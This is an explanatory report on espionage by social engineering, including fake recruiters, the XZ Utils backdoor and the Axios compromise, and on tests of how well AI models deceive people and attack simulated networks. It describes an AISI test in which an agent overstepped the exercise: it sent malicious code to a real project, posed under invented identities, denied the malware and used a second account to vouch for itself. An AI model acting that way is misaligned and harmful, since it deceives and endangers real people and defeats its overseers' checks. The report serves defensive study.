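From mid-February to April 2026, Iranian hackers posed as recruiters to reach software engineers in aviation. Lyngaas reported in *Iranian hackers are targeting aviation, oil and gas companies in espionage scheme* that they also targeted an American oil and gas firm and organisations in Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, thought two more Middle Eastern organisations were likely targets, according to The Jerusalem Post.

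A job offer appeals to the target's ambition and gives a stranger a good reason to ask about their work. It also discourages the target from seeking advice, because an engineer who is thinking of leaving will probably not tell the company's security staff about the recruiter.

North Koreans also use false or stolen identities to get hired for remote IT work, and the employer then gives them an account and access to its systems. Mandiant found them in technology, finance, healthcare, government and other sectors in 2025. Insiders were behind 6% of the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify, and most of the malicious insiders in its investigations were these North Korean workers. Several worked undetected for more than a year.

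The scheme exploits remote hiring, in which an employer may never meet the worker. Its main purpose is to earn money for the North Korean government, so a worker who does the job adequately has little reason to do anything suspicious. But the government still gains a valid account on the employer's systems, which it could later use for theft or sabotage.

### Trust won in an open-source project

Anyone can propose changes to an open-source project, and its maintainers decide which to accept. XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used across Linux systems, had one main maintainer, Lasse Collin, who was unpaid. An attacker using the name Jia Tan became its second maintainer.

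*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the deception from public emails and code records. Jia Tan sent a harmless first contribution in October 2021 and followed it with more useful work. In spring 2022, people using other names began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressing for a new maintainer. Collin, the maintainer, replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that he had long-term mental health problems, but the pressure continued. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023.

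In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a back door among the project's test files. It would have let an attacker run commands on certain Linux servers without logging in. Accounts with no history then urged Linux distributors to adopt the altered version. That version reached test editions of Debian and Fedora before a developer, Andres Freund, found the back door and reported it on 29 March, five weeks after it was added.

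The maintainer's sense of duty, exhaustion and need for help all helped the attacker. Jia Tan was helpful for so long that handing over responsibility looked like good management. The Intercept (2024) noted that as co-maintainer Jia Tan could add code without anyone else's approval, so this one deception removed the project's main check.

Nobody has established who Jia Tan was. The long preparation and lack of obvious profit are consistent with a state, but a patient individual could have done much of the same work. A contributor to the security mailing list run by Openwall (2024) pointed out that programmers can fake the time zones recorded with their code, which makes those time zones poor evidence. BTW Media notes that the public record does not prove that all the accounts belonged to one person or organisation. Cox thought the accounts that pressed Collin were probably fakes created for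 the purpose, since their addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

The culprit in a similar 2026 attack is better known, and the preparation was much shorter. North Korean hackers posed as the founder of a real company to deceive Jason Saayman, lead maintainer of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. According to The Hacker News (2026), they copied the founder's likeness and invited Saayman to a convincing company workspace. Windows Central dates the first contact to about two weeks before the hackers compromised the library on 31 March. They did not have to spend more than a year earning the right to publish releases, as Jia Tan did, because they deceived someone who already had it.

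### How many intrusions begin with deception

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim, began 11% of intrusions, second only to software flaws at 32%. Stolen credentials began 9%, and email phishing began 6%.

The 17% figure for phishing probably understates how often attackers use deception. Mandiant counts a case under stolen credentials when the first sign of trouble is a valid log-in, even if someone tricked the owner out of the password months earlier. It also separately counts ClickFix, in which attackers use a web page to persuade people to run harmful commands on their own computers. It classes the North Korean workers as insiders.

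Other companies' figures differ widely:

- Software flaws began 31% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 report and credential abuse 13%, according to Security Point Break (2026). Part of the fall in credential abuse came from Verizon's decision to count pretexting, the use of an invented story to deceive someone, separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data come from Verizon itself, incident responders, police and industry.
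- Unit 42 attributed 65% of initial access to "identity-based techniques", which include both deception and the misuse of credentials, and 22% to software flaws, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026). A year earlier, Palo Alto Networks' *Social Engineering on the Rise* (2025) put social engineering alone at over a third of cases.

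Definitions explain only part of the gap. Mandiant's phishing and stolen-credential cases add up to 26%, still far below Unit 42's 65%, so the two companies must also have different kinds of client or classify doubtful cases differently. Unit 42 (2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents at large organisations that had called for outside help. The figures also depend on the kind of system. SecurityWeek reports that in Mandiant's investigations of cloud services, 23% of intrusions began with voice phishing and only 6% with software flaws.

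These figures are a poor guide to what states do because they mix state groups with criminals and miss intrusions that nobody noticed. They also under-represent the journalists, academics and exiles APT42 targets, because these people rarely hire an incident-response company when someone breaks into their personal email. Mandiant had confirmed just over 30 APT42 operations by 2022 but thought the true number was almost certainly much higher, partly because the group targets personal accounts.

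Criminals were behind much of the recent rise in voice phishing. Mandiant describes how members of one group, which overlaps with the Scattered Spider gang, phoned company help desks and pretended to be employees who needed a password reset. In the first half of 2025, another group talked staff into giving it access to their companies' cloud data, and the victims later received extortion demands under the name ShinyHunters. Criminals have also bribed contractors for their credentials. Investigators therefore need more than evidence of a skilled impersonation before they blame a state for an intrusion. They also need other evidence, such as the choice of victim and what the intruder took.

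### What deception costs in labour

These methods need different skills and very different amounts of time.

| Method | Research | Language and persona | Time in the published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | The target's field and the institutions it deals with | One convincing message | As little as a day after the event it refers to |
| Rapport under a false identity | The target's work, contacts and interests | Fluent correspondence, consistent over many messages | 37 days for APT42's journalist; years for "Marcella Flores" |
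| False recruiter | The target's skills and career | A believable employer and vacancy | A campaign of about two and a half months |
| False employee | What the employer looks for and checks | An identity that survives hiring, and the ability to do the job | Often months of daily work |
| Trust in an open-source project | The code and the maintainer's circumstances | Real programming, probably with several supporting personas | Two years and four months before the XZ back door |

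Writing 37 days of emails may take only a few hours, and one operator can keep several conversations going. But each conversation still needs someone who knows the subject, remembers what the persona has said and writes well enough to pass as a colleague.

Internal documents from Charming Kitten, leaked online in October 2025, give some idea of the staff involved. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an office with salaried operators, attendance records and a separate phishing team. Operators reported their hours and phishing success rates each month, and supervisors reviewed these reports. Another team read compromised mailboxes and passed useful material to analysts. According to the security company CloudSEK, leaked timesheets show individuals working from about 164 to more than 200 hours a month.

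The timesheets may not belong to the people who wrote the 37-day correspondence, because DomainTools treats Charming Kitten and APT42 as the same group, while Mandiant distinguishes APT42 from a sister group, APT35. The timesheets still show that an Iranian intelligence unit has to ration its operators' time. DomainTools found that quotas pushed staff to prioritise volume and reuse templates, which made the group easier to recognise.

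Until now, a group that wanted to hold twice as many convincing conversations has needed about twice as many capable writers. These writers spend much of their time reading about people and writing to them, often in a foreign language, and AI might greatly reduce that work.

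## How well can AI deceive people to get access?

In experiments, AI-written phishing emails have drawn as many clicks as emails written by an expert, and an AI chat partner has won more trust in a week than human partners did. There is good evidence that AI can write deceptive messages, fair evidence that it can research targets, and thinner evidence that it can keep up a deception once the person replies. State-linked groups and criminals already use AI for parts of this work, but people choose the victims and usually complete the attack. No public report up to early December 2026 appears to describe an AI agent that chose a person, deceived them and got into a real system as a result. One agent tried to do this in July 2026 and failed.

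### The 2024 phishing experiment

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, emailed 101 volunteers whom they had recruited mostly around universities. They put each volunteer at random into one of four groups and counted how many opened the link in the email:

- 12% of those who got an ordinary scam email
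- 54% of those who got an email by human experts
- 54% of those who got an email that an AI had researched, written and sent without help
- 56% of those who got an AI's email that a person could correct first

Studies a year earlier had found that AI needed a person's help to match experts.

A click shows that the reader received the email and believed it enough to open a link. The experiment ended at the click, but an intruder usually needs the reader to do more, such as type a password into a false page, approve a second log-in check or run a file. Some people who click will not go that far. The volunteers had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they may have been more willing than most people to open a link from a stranger. But only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email.

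Each group had about 25 people, so the higher rates have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. The results are precise enough to show that the tailored emails worked better than the ordinary scam, but not that AI and experts are equally good.

The experts wrote one message for their whole group, whereas the AI wrote a separate message for each person. The AI's research on individuals therefore brought no measurable advantage over a good message aimed at students and researchers in general. Heiding and colleagues expected the single message to do worse with a larger and more varied audience, but they did not test this.

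### Writing a convincing message

In a later test on real inboxes, Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% per email sent. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received up to three messages within a few days, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

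No group received emails written by human scammers, so the experiment shows that AI can fool some older people but not that it does so better than a person. The lower rate also doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool than students, because the 2025 emails came from templates, while the 2024 AI emails drew on each recipient's work.

The 2026 studies measured what people thought of messages, not how they responded to them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated about 18,000 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people and compared them with about 4,000 real phishing emails. Readers found the AI's emails less suspicious, but no target ever received one. The real emails came from an industry archive, which presumably holds more mass-market fraud than careful phishing by state groups.

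*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compared how convincing AI-written messages were at four levels of workplace detail. Participants said whether they would open the link in a hypothetical situation. Their answers are better evidence of how convincing a message seems than of how often it would get a busy employee to open the link.

These studies are strong evidence that AI can write messages ordinary readers accept. None shows that AI writes better than a skilled person who has had time to prepare, but the two inbox experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

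### Researching a target

The AI tool in the 2024 experiment searched the web for information about each volunteer and usually stopped after two to five sources. Heiding and colleagues judged its profiles accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person. The volunteers had given their university affiliation and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find.

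Researching the recipients seems to have made the emails more believable. When volunteers explained their reactions, about 40% of those in the AI groups mentioned the personal details as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

An attacker may not need to know much about a target. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that a model could get most of the usable information about a person from ten to fifteen posts. A typical profile contained eight or nine names of people, places, organisations and the like. The resulting emails contained between 17 and 50 such names, most of them invented, and usually only one or two true details about the reader. The deception works if the reader recognises the true detail and doesn't check the rest. A diplomat who phones the colleague named in an invitation would discover the fraud.

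The evidence is fair rather than strong, because the accuracy figures come from one experiment on people unusually visible online. A search tool may find far less about an engineer at a water company than about a published academic. Attackers also use AI for research, as described below, which is further evidence that it helps.

### Keeping up the deception when the person replies

APT42's operators wrote to one target for 37 days before sending a link. The closest experiment, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), lasted a week. Volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for a study of online relationships. One partner was an AI agent, but the volunteers thought both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% (about ten) installed it for the AI and 18%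 (about four) for the human. They also gave the AI higher trust scores.

The volunteers sent most of their messages to the AI, and one called it a very good listener. Its advantage may have come partly from keeping the conversation going more than a university employee would. An attacker would benefit from this too, since a program can easily keep up a long conversation.

Several features of the study limit what the gap shows. The human partners had six hours of training and none of a professional's experience. They also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful. The volunteers had agreed to talk to each stranger for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas an APT has to get a busy official to reply at all. It may also have to discuss Iranian politics convincingly while posing as somebody the official can look up.

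The experiment also cannot show how well AI deceives especially vulnerable people. Gressel and colleagues screened out volunteers in severe distress, whereas romance scammers look for signs of loneliness.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had AI callers telephone 240 people who were playing employees of a fictitious company (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*). The callers persuaded 52% of them to disclose sensitive information. The figure was 77% among people who had received no warning about such calls and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

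This is the largest of these experiments, but the information was invented, so participants who gave it away lost nothing. No group spoke to a human caller, so we don't know whether a person would have done better. *ScamAgents* (2025) made that comparison using only transcripts. Raters read 50 from simulated AI scam calls and 50 from real scam calls, and scored the AI slightly lower for plausibility (3.4 against 3.6) and persuasiveness (3.6 against 3.9). *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) found that agents could carry out the practical steps of common phone scams, but did not test whether they could persuade anyone.

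AI can therefore hold a deceptive conversation and sometimes get what it asks for. Few public studies have tested whether it can do so with a wary target, over weeks and with real access at stake.

### What attackers have used AI for

State-linked groups use AI heavily to prepare deceptions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that many of them use it throughout their attacks, especially for reconnaissance and social engineering. According to PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used*, Google named groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia that used language models to study targets and write phishing lures quickly.

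Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) gives examples of how attackers use AI to research their targets. Attackers asked AI models who reports to whom in the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, and which outside firms those companies deal with. One attacker tried to identify the exact computer model a particular person used and asked for photographs of the person with it. Google can see such requests when attackers use its own model, Gemini. The requests are good evidence of what attackers want from AI, but they do not show how many victims the resulting messages fooled.

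The table below lists published cases that include more about the outcome. Most appear in *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger that grades the evidence for AI's role in each attack. The last row comes from Gressel and colleagues' interviews with people who had worked in Southeast Asian scam compounds, many of whom had been trafficked.

| Case | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
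| Retool, a software company, August 2023 | Probably imitated an IT colleague's voice | Called an employee, obtained a log-in code and used it to get in |
| Arup, an engineering firm, January 2024 | Imitated senior staff on a video call | Chose the employee, gave the instructions and collected about $25 million |
| KnowBe4, a security training company, July 2024 | Altered the photograph of a false job applicant | A North Korean worker sat the interviews and took the job under a stolen identity |
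| Scam compounds, 2024–25 | Translated messages, drafted replies and swapped faces in short video calls | Screened victims, pasted in the replies and took the money |

The ledger rates AI's role as confirmed in the Arup and KnowBe4 cases and one grade lower in the Retool case. It also lists APT42's use of Gemini for phishing, reported in January 2025, as a confirmed case of AI assisting a person.

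In each of these cases, people were already running the deception, and AI removed a particular obstacle for them, such as having to sound like a colleague or know Portuguese. The Arup fraud produced a payment rather than network access, but the Retool call shows how the same method can begin an intrusion.

The scam compounds are a useful test of how far automation has gone because they have strong financial reasons to replace people. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by following scripts. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 reported using ChatGPT daily, but none described AI handling the whole trust-building stage by itself. They said that trafficked workers still cost less than the AI service, and that managers let only their most experienced people make the final request for money.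 Falling AI prices could remove the workers' cost advantage fairly soon.

### Has an agent deceived anyone by itself?

The nearest public case comes from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some agents attempting a hacking exercise began acting against real people and organisations on the internet. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 attempts, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

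In the most serious attempt, an agent running on Mythos 5 found an open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and researched the project's two maintainers. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised AISI's technical report, it emailed both maintainers under invented identities. When another person warned publicly that the change was malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. A maintainer rejected the change.

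The supporting accounts in the AISI episode resemble those in the XZ Utils deception, but Jia Tan spent more than a year earning trust, while the whole AISI episode lasted about a day and a half. The agent asked for trust before doing anything to earn it, which probably made the fraud easier to recognise.

The agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment, but not by deceiving the person who ran the code there. That person suspected the code was malicious and wanted to see what it would do. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

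AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the model developers' safeguards, so the episode is weak evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would do this. AISI also could not establish when the agent understood that the maintainers and the person who ran the code were real, but the steps it took would have been the same either way.

Other recent incidents do not show how well AI can deceive people to get access. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported AISI's view that OpenAI and Anthropic models had not deceived people in earlier break-ins during tests. An agent that someone directed at the AI company Perplexity in late 2026 looked for software flaws and credentials that had been left exposed, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

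The ledger classifies 25 of its 289 attacks up to 17 November 2026 as run by AI on its own. The classification is based on how much of the attack the AI carried out, and a fully automated attack doesn't have to deceive anyone. Agents may have less need to deceive people when they can try thousands of routes into a system in minutes and a person may take days to answer an email.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened. A victim sees only the messages, which would look much the same whether a person or an agent wrote them. Investigators might need the attacker's own records, or the AI company's, to tell the difference.

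### More attempts or more success?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that AI mainly increases the number of attempts, not the share that succeed. *Engineered Persuasion* makes the related point that easier writing does not make every message equally convincing.

On the 2024 figures, the sceptic is right about attackers who already employ experts, because the AI only matched the experts' 54%. But the AI was much cheaper. Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes per person researching and writing to four people by hand, while the AI did the same work for about four cents per person. At those rates, a thousand targets would take one person 14 working weeks, or cost $40 with AI, not counting the work of building the tool.

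Attackers who could previously send only bulk email gain in both ways. Their messages could perform like the tailored ones, which drew more than four times as many clicks as the ordinary scam. Gressel and colleagues' experiment also weakens the sceptic's case, since the AI's requests succeeded more often than a person's. However, that result depends on a difference of about six people and on inexperienced human partners.

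Email phishing's share of the real intrusions Mandiant investigated fell from 14% to 6% in a year. Other routes may have grown faster, and the count misses some phishing, but the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already made email the easiest way in.

An intruder can also make up for a low success rate with more attempts, because one foothold may be enough. If each recipient clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients clicks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the 54% rate of the 2024 experiment, three emails give a 90% chance of a click. At the 4.5% rate per email among the older volunteers, reaching the same 90% chance takes 50 emails, which would cost about $2 at the 2024 price.

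One suspicious recipient can warn the rest, so the recipients are not independent. Fifty emails also give defenders fifty chances to notice the campaign. A criminal may accept that risk and move on to another company, but a group that hopes to stay in a network for years has good reason to send three careful messages instead.

Sending more messages helps least when the target is a single exile or official, because there is nobody else to try. AI would help a group like APT42 more by saving its operators' time, but the published experiments have not yet tested AI on month-long conversations.

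## What can AI agents do inside a network in controlled tests?

By mid-2026, the best AI agents could start from one foothold in a small, poorly defended simulated company network and take over all of it in most attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours to do the same. Agents have done worse against basic defences and in a simulated industrial plant. Few public tests include defenders who respond to an attack, so the results are much better evidence about weak networks than about strong ones.

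### Puzzles, exploit benchmarks and ranges

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag puzzle, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in one target to read hidden text called the "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers puzzles at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, solved them 73% of the time.

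Puzzles are cheap to run and easy to score, so they are useful for tracking progress. But their designers have isolated the problem and made sure it has a solution, so the agent never has to decide which of twenty machines is worth attacking or recall a password it found several hundred actions earlier.

Exploit benchmarks test in more depth whether an agent can turn a known flaw into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It scores partial progress on a 16-point scale, and an agent gets full marks only if it runs code of its own choosing on the target. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 132 complete exploits by Claude Mythos 5 and 99 by Claude Opus 5, compared with 2 by the earlier Opus 4.8. A larger benchmark,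 ExploitGym, has 869 flaws, and some runs of it led to a breach of real systems.

These benchmarks give the agent the flaw and end once the exploit works. In a real intrusion, a working exploit might provide initial access or privilege escalation, but most of the intruder's work would remain.

A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attack or defence skills. The agent starts at one point and has to work through many machines and accounts to reach a defined goal, such as copying certain data or disrupting a piece of equipment. This is the closest of these tests to a real breach. At the water utility that Volt Typhoon entered, the intruders had to use each machine and credential to reach the next. An agent on a range likewise has to explore, keep track of what it has found, choose a route and notice when that route won't reach the goal, and an agent that is excellent at puzzles can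 still fail at any of these.

### Why a chain is harder than its links

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. At 95% per step, which would be an excellent score on a set of puzzles, the chance of completing 30 steps is 0.95^30, or about 21%.

Real agents usually get more than one try. If the agent can try each step up to *k* times, its chance of finishing becomes (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*. Allowing one retry per step raises that chance from 21% to 93%. The last column of this table adds a defender. The agent can still retry without limit, but we assume for illustration that each failure carries a 10% risk that somebody notices and evicts it.

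| Success per try | Chance of finishing 30 steps, no retries | With one retry per step | With unlimited retries and a 10% risk of eviction per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.002% | 6% | 28% |
| 90% | 4% | 74% | 72% |
| 95% | 21% | 93% | 85% |
| 99% | 74% | Over 99% | 97% |

With unlimited retries and nobody watching, every agent in the table would eventually finish. An agent on an undefended network can therefore make up for mediocre accuracy by noticing its mistakes and trying again. On a defended network, each mistake gives defenders a chance to detect the agent. To complete 30 steps, the 70% agent would fail about 13 times along the way, while the 99% agent would usually not fail at all.

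Retries help only when failure is partly bad luck, because an agent that lacks the skill for a step will fail there however often it tries. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model for 11 steps and then stalled. The record of a run does not show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

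### The simulated company network

AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the agent starts with no credentials and has to steal them as it goes. The agent is already connected to the network at the start, so the range does not test initial access.

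Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. AISI put the cost of one such attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

The results below come from AISI's tests. The result for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from AISI's joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

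| Model | Date | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 11 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 (results published) | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
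| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Finished 8 of 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 steps on average; finished 1 of 10 attempts |

No model had finished the range before Mythos Preview. Three months later, Opus 5 was finishing it most of the time. The improvement was more gradual than these completion rates make it look. If each step were a single independent try, finishing 3 attempts in 10 would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, and finishing 8 in 10 would require 99.3%, so a gain of three percentage points per step would turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The average number of steps completed rose more steadily, from about 11 to 16 to 22 over five months, and UK AISI and CAISI put the strongest American models at 28.5 in July.

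Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model that finishes 8 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 50% to 94%, and one that finishes 6 of 10, from about 31% to 83%. Opus 5 is therefore not clearly better at this than Mythos Preview, and AISI described the two as comparable.

An attacker with money could do better than the table suggests. A model that finishes 3 attempts in 10 has an 83% chance of finishing at least one of five. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, and expected it to get further with a larger budget. On the other hand, the testers ran the American models with their developers' safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer could not get as much from those models as the testers did.

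### The trend since 2025

AISI also tracks progress with its shorter tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, the length for leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated that it doubled every eight months.

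Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. It is hard to tell by how much, because AISI's tasks were not long enough to show the models' limits. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI timed experts on little more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact length in hours. Results from METR, a non-profit that does similar work on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that the trend is a quirk of AISI's tasks.

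The best public evidence on how well models released in autumn 2026 carry out long attacks comes from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. An agent has to carry out a whole operation, including choosing between branches and recovering from errors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, completed none of the scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios.

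Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 47% on nine challenges from the same benchmark. The companies may not have run the same challenges, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking their models. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its cybersecurity tests.

### How big a jump was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described its hacking skills as a leap. It gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Sceptics suspected this was marketing, partly because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good and its release caused no disaster.

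In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested the claim against the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

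Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Epoch's intervals overlap a little, but the newer and harder exploit benchmarks show a clear difference between the models.

Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws it already knows about. The evidence on how well models find flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and people who search much harder will find more with any competent tool. Epoch AI also cited a claim by the security start-up AISLE that some small models could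 recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The most informative case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. Curl is among the most closely examined programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Even so, the result suggests that earlier models had been finding most of the flaws.

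Epoch concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was uncertain and probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. An agent that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves human reviewers a lot of time but also saves time for attackers. In Mandiant's investigations, software flaws were the most common way into a network, so exploits that are easy to write would help attackers most with initial entry, a stage that AISI's ranges leave out.

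### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Anthropic and OpenAI run their best models on their own computers, where they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes available to everyone.

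In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the cyber range "The Last Ones". AISI considered the range result weaker evidence because it had far fewer ranges than short tasks.

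Kimi K3, released the same month, got further than GLM-5.2, finishing "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But UK AISI and CAISI found that it fully exploited none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models exploited 20 on average. An agent can evidently get through a weak network without being able to write a difficult exploit, because outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords offer easier routes.

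The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October, is that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI based its estimate on comparisons with models from before the April jump, and warned that open-weight developers might not repeat that jump on the same schedule.

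Even a model half a year behind the leading ones can do damage. Epoch AI reported later in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. It produced them after developers had published the security fixes but before users received them.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt at "The Last Ones" costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make dozens of attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus 4.6. However, DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, and repeated attempts don't help if they always stall at the same point.

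### What the ranges leave out

"The Last Ones" has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also planted a complete attack path. A real network may have no such path, or it may have several, since a company with thousands of machines has more old software and forgotten accounts than a range with twenty. An agent might also waste much of its budget on a real network's switched-off machines, out-of-date records and systems that nobody remembers installing.

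AISI has since built a harder range, "Doing Life", with 23 steps. Every machine runs antivirus software, older and weaker protocols are disabled, and the network rejects traffic altered in transit. As of July 2026, no model had finished it. According to AISI results published by Anthropic, Opus 5 reached step 22 in its best run, while Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached step 21 in theirs. On average, though, Opus 5 completed fewer steps than either of them. These ordinary precautions seem to have made the agents less reliable but did not keep them out of most of the network, and nobody was responding to what the agents did.

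CyScenarioBench adds simulated employees, some more alert than others, and monitoring that reacts to the agent. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on it, which is the best public evidence that agents can cope with some resistance. A scripted monitor is still easier to deal with than an experienced analyst, who can become suspicious, look at what else an account has done and change the rules during the attack.

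Irregular tested Astra's skills separately, using a small sample of 22 challenges in total. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It succeeded 52% of the time at evasion, or avoiding detection by defenders, compared with 51% for its predecessor. Evasion was the only skill that had not clearly improved, and it is the one an intruder most needs on a defended network.

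Irregular also tests agents on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 of these challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In these tests, Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. Irregular is reporting them to the developers.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
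| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

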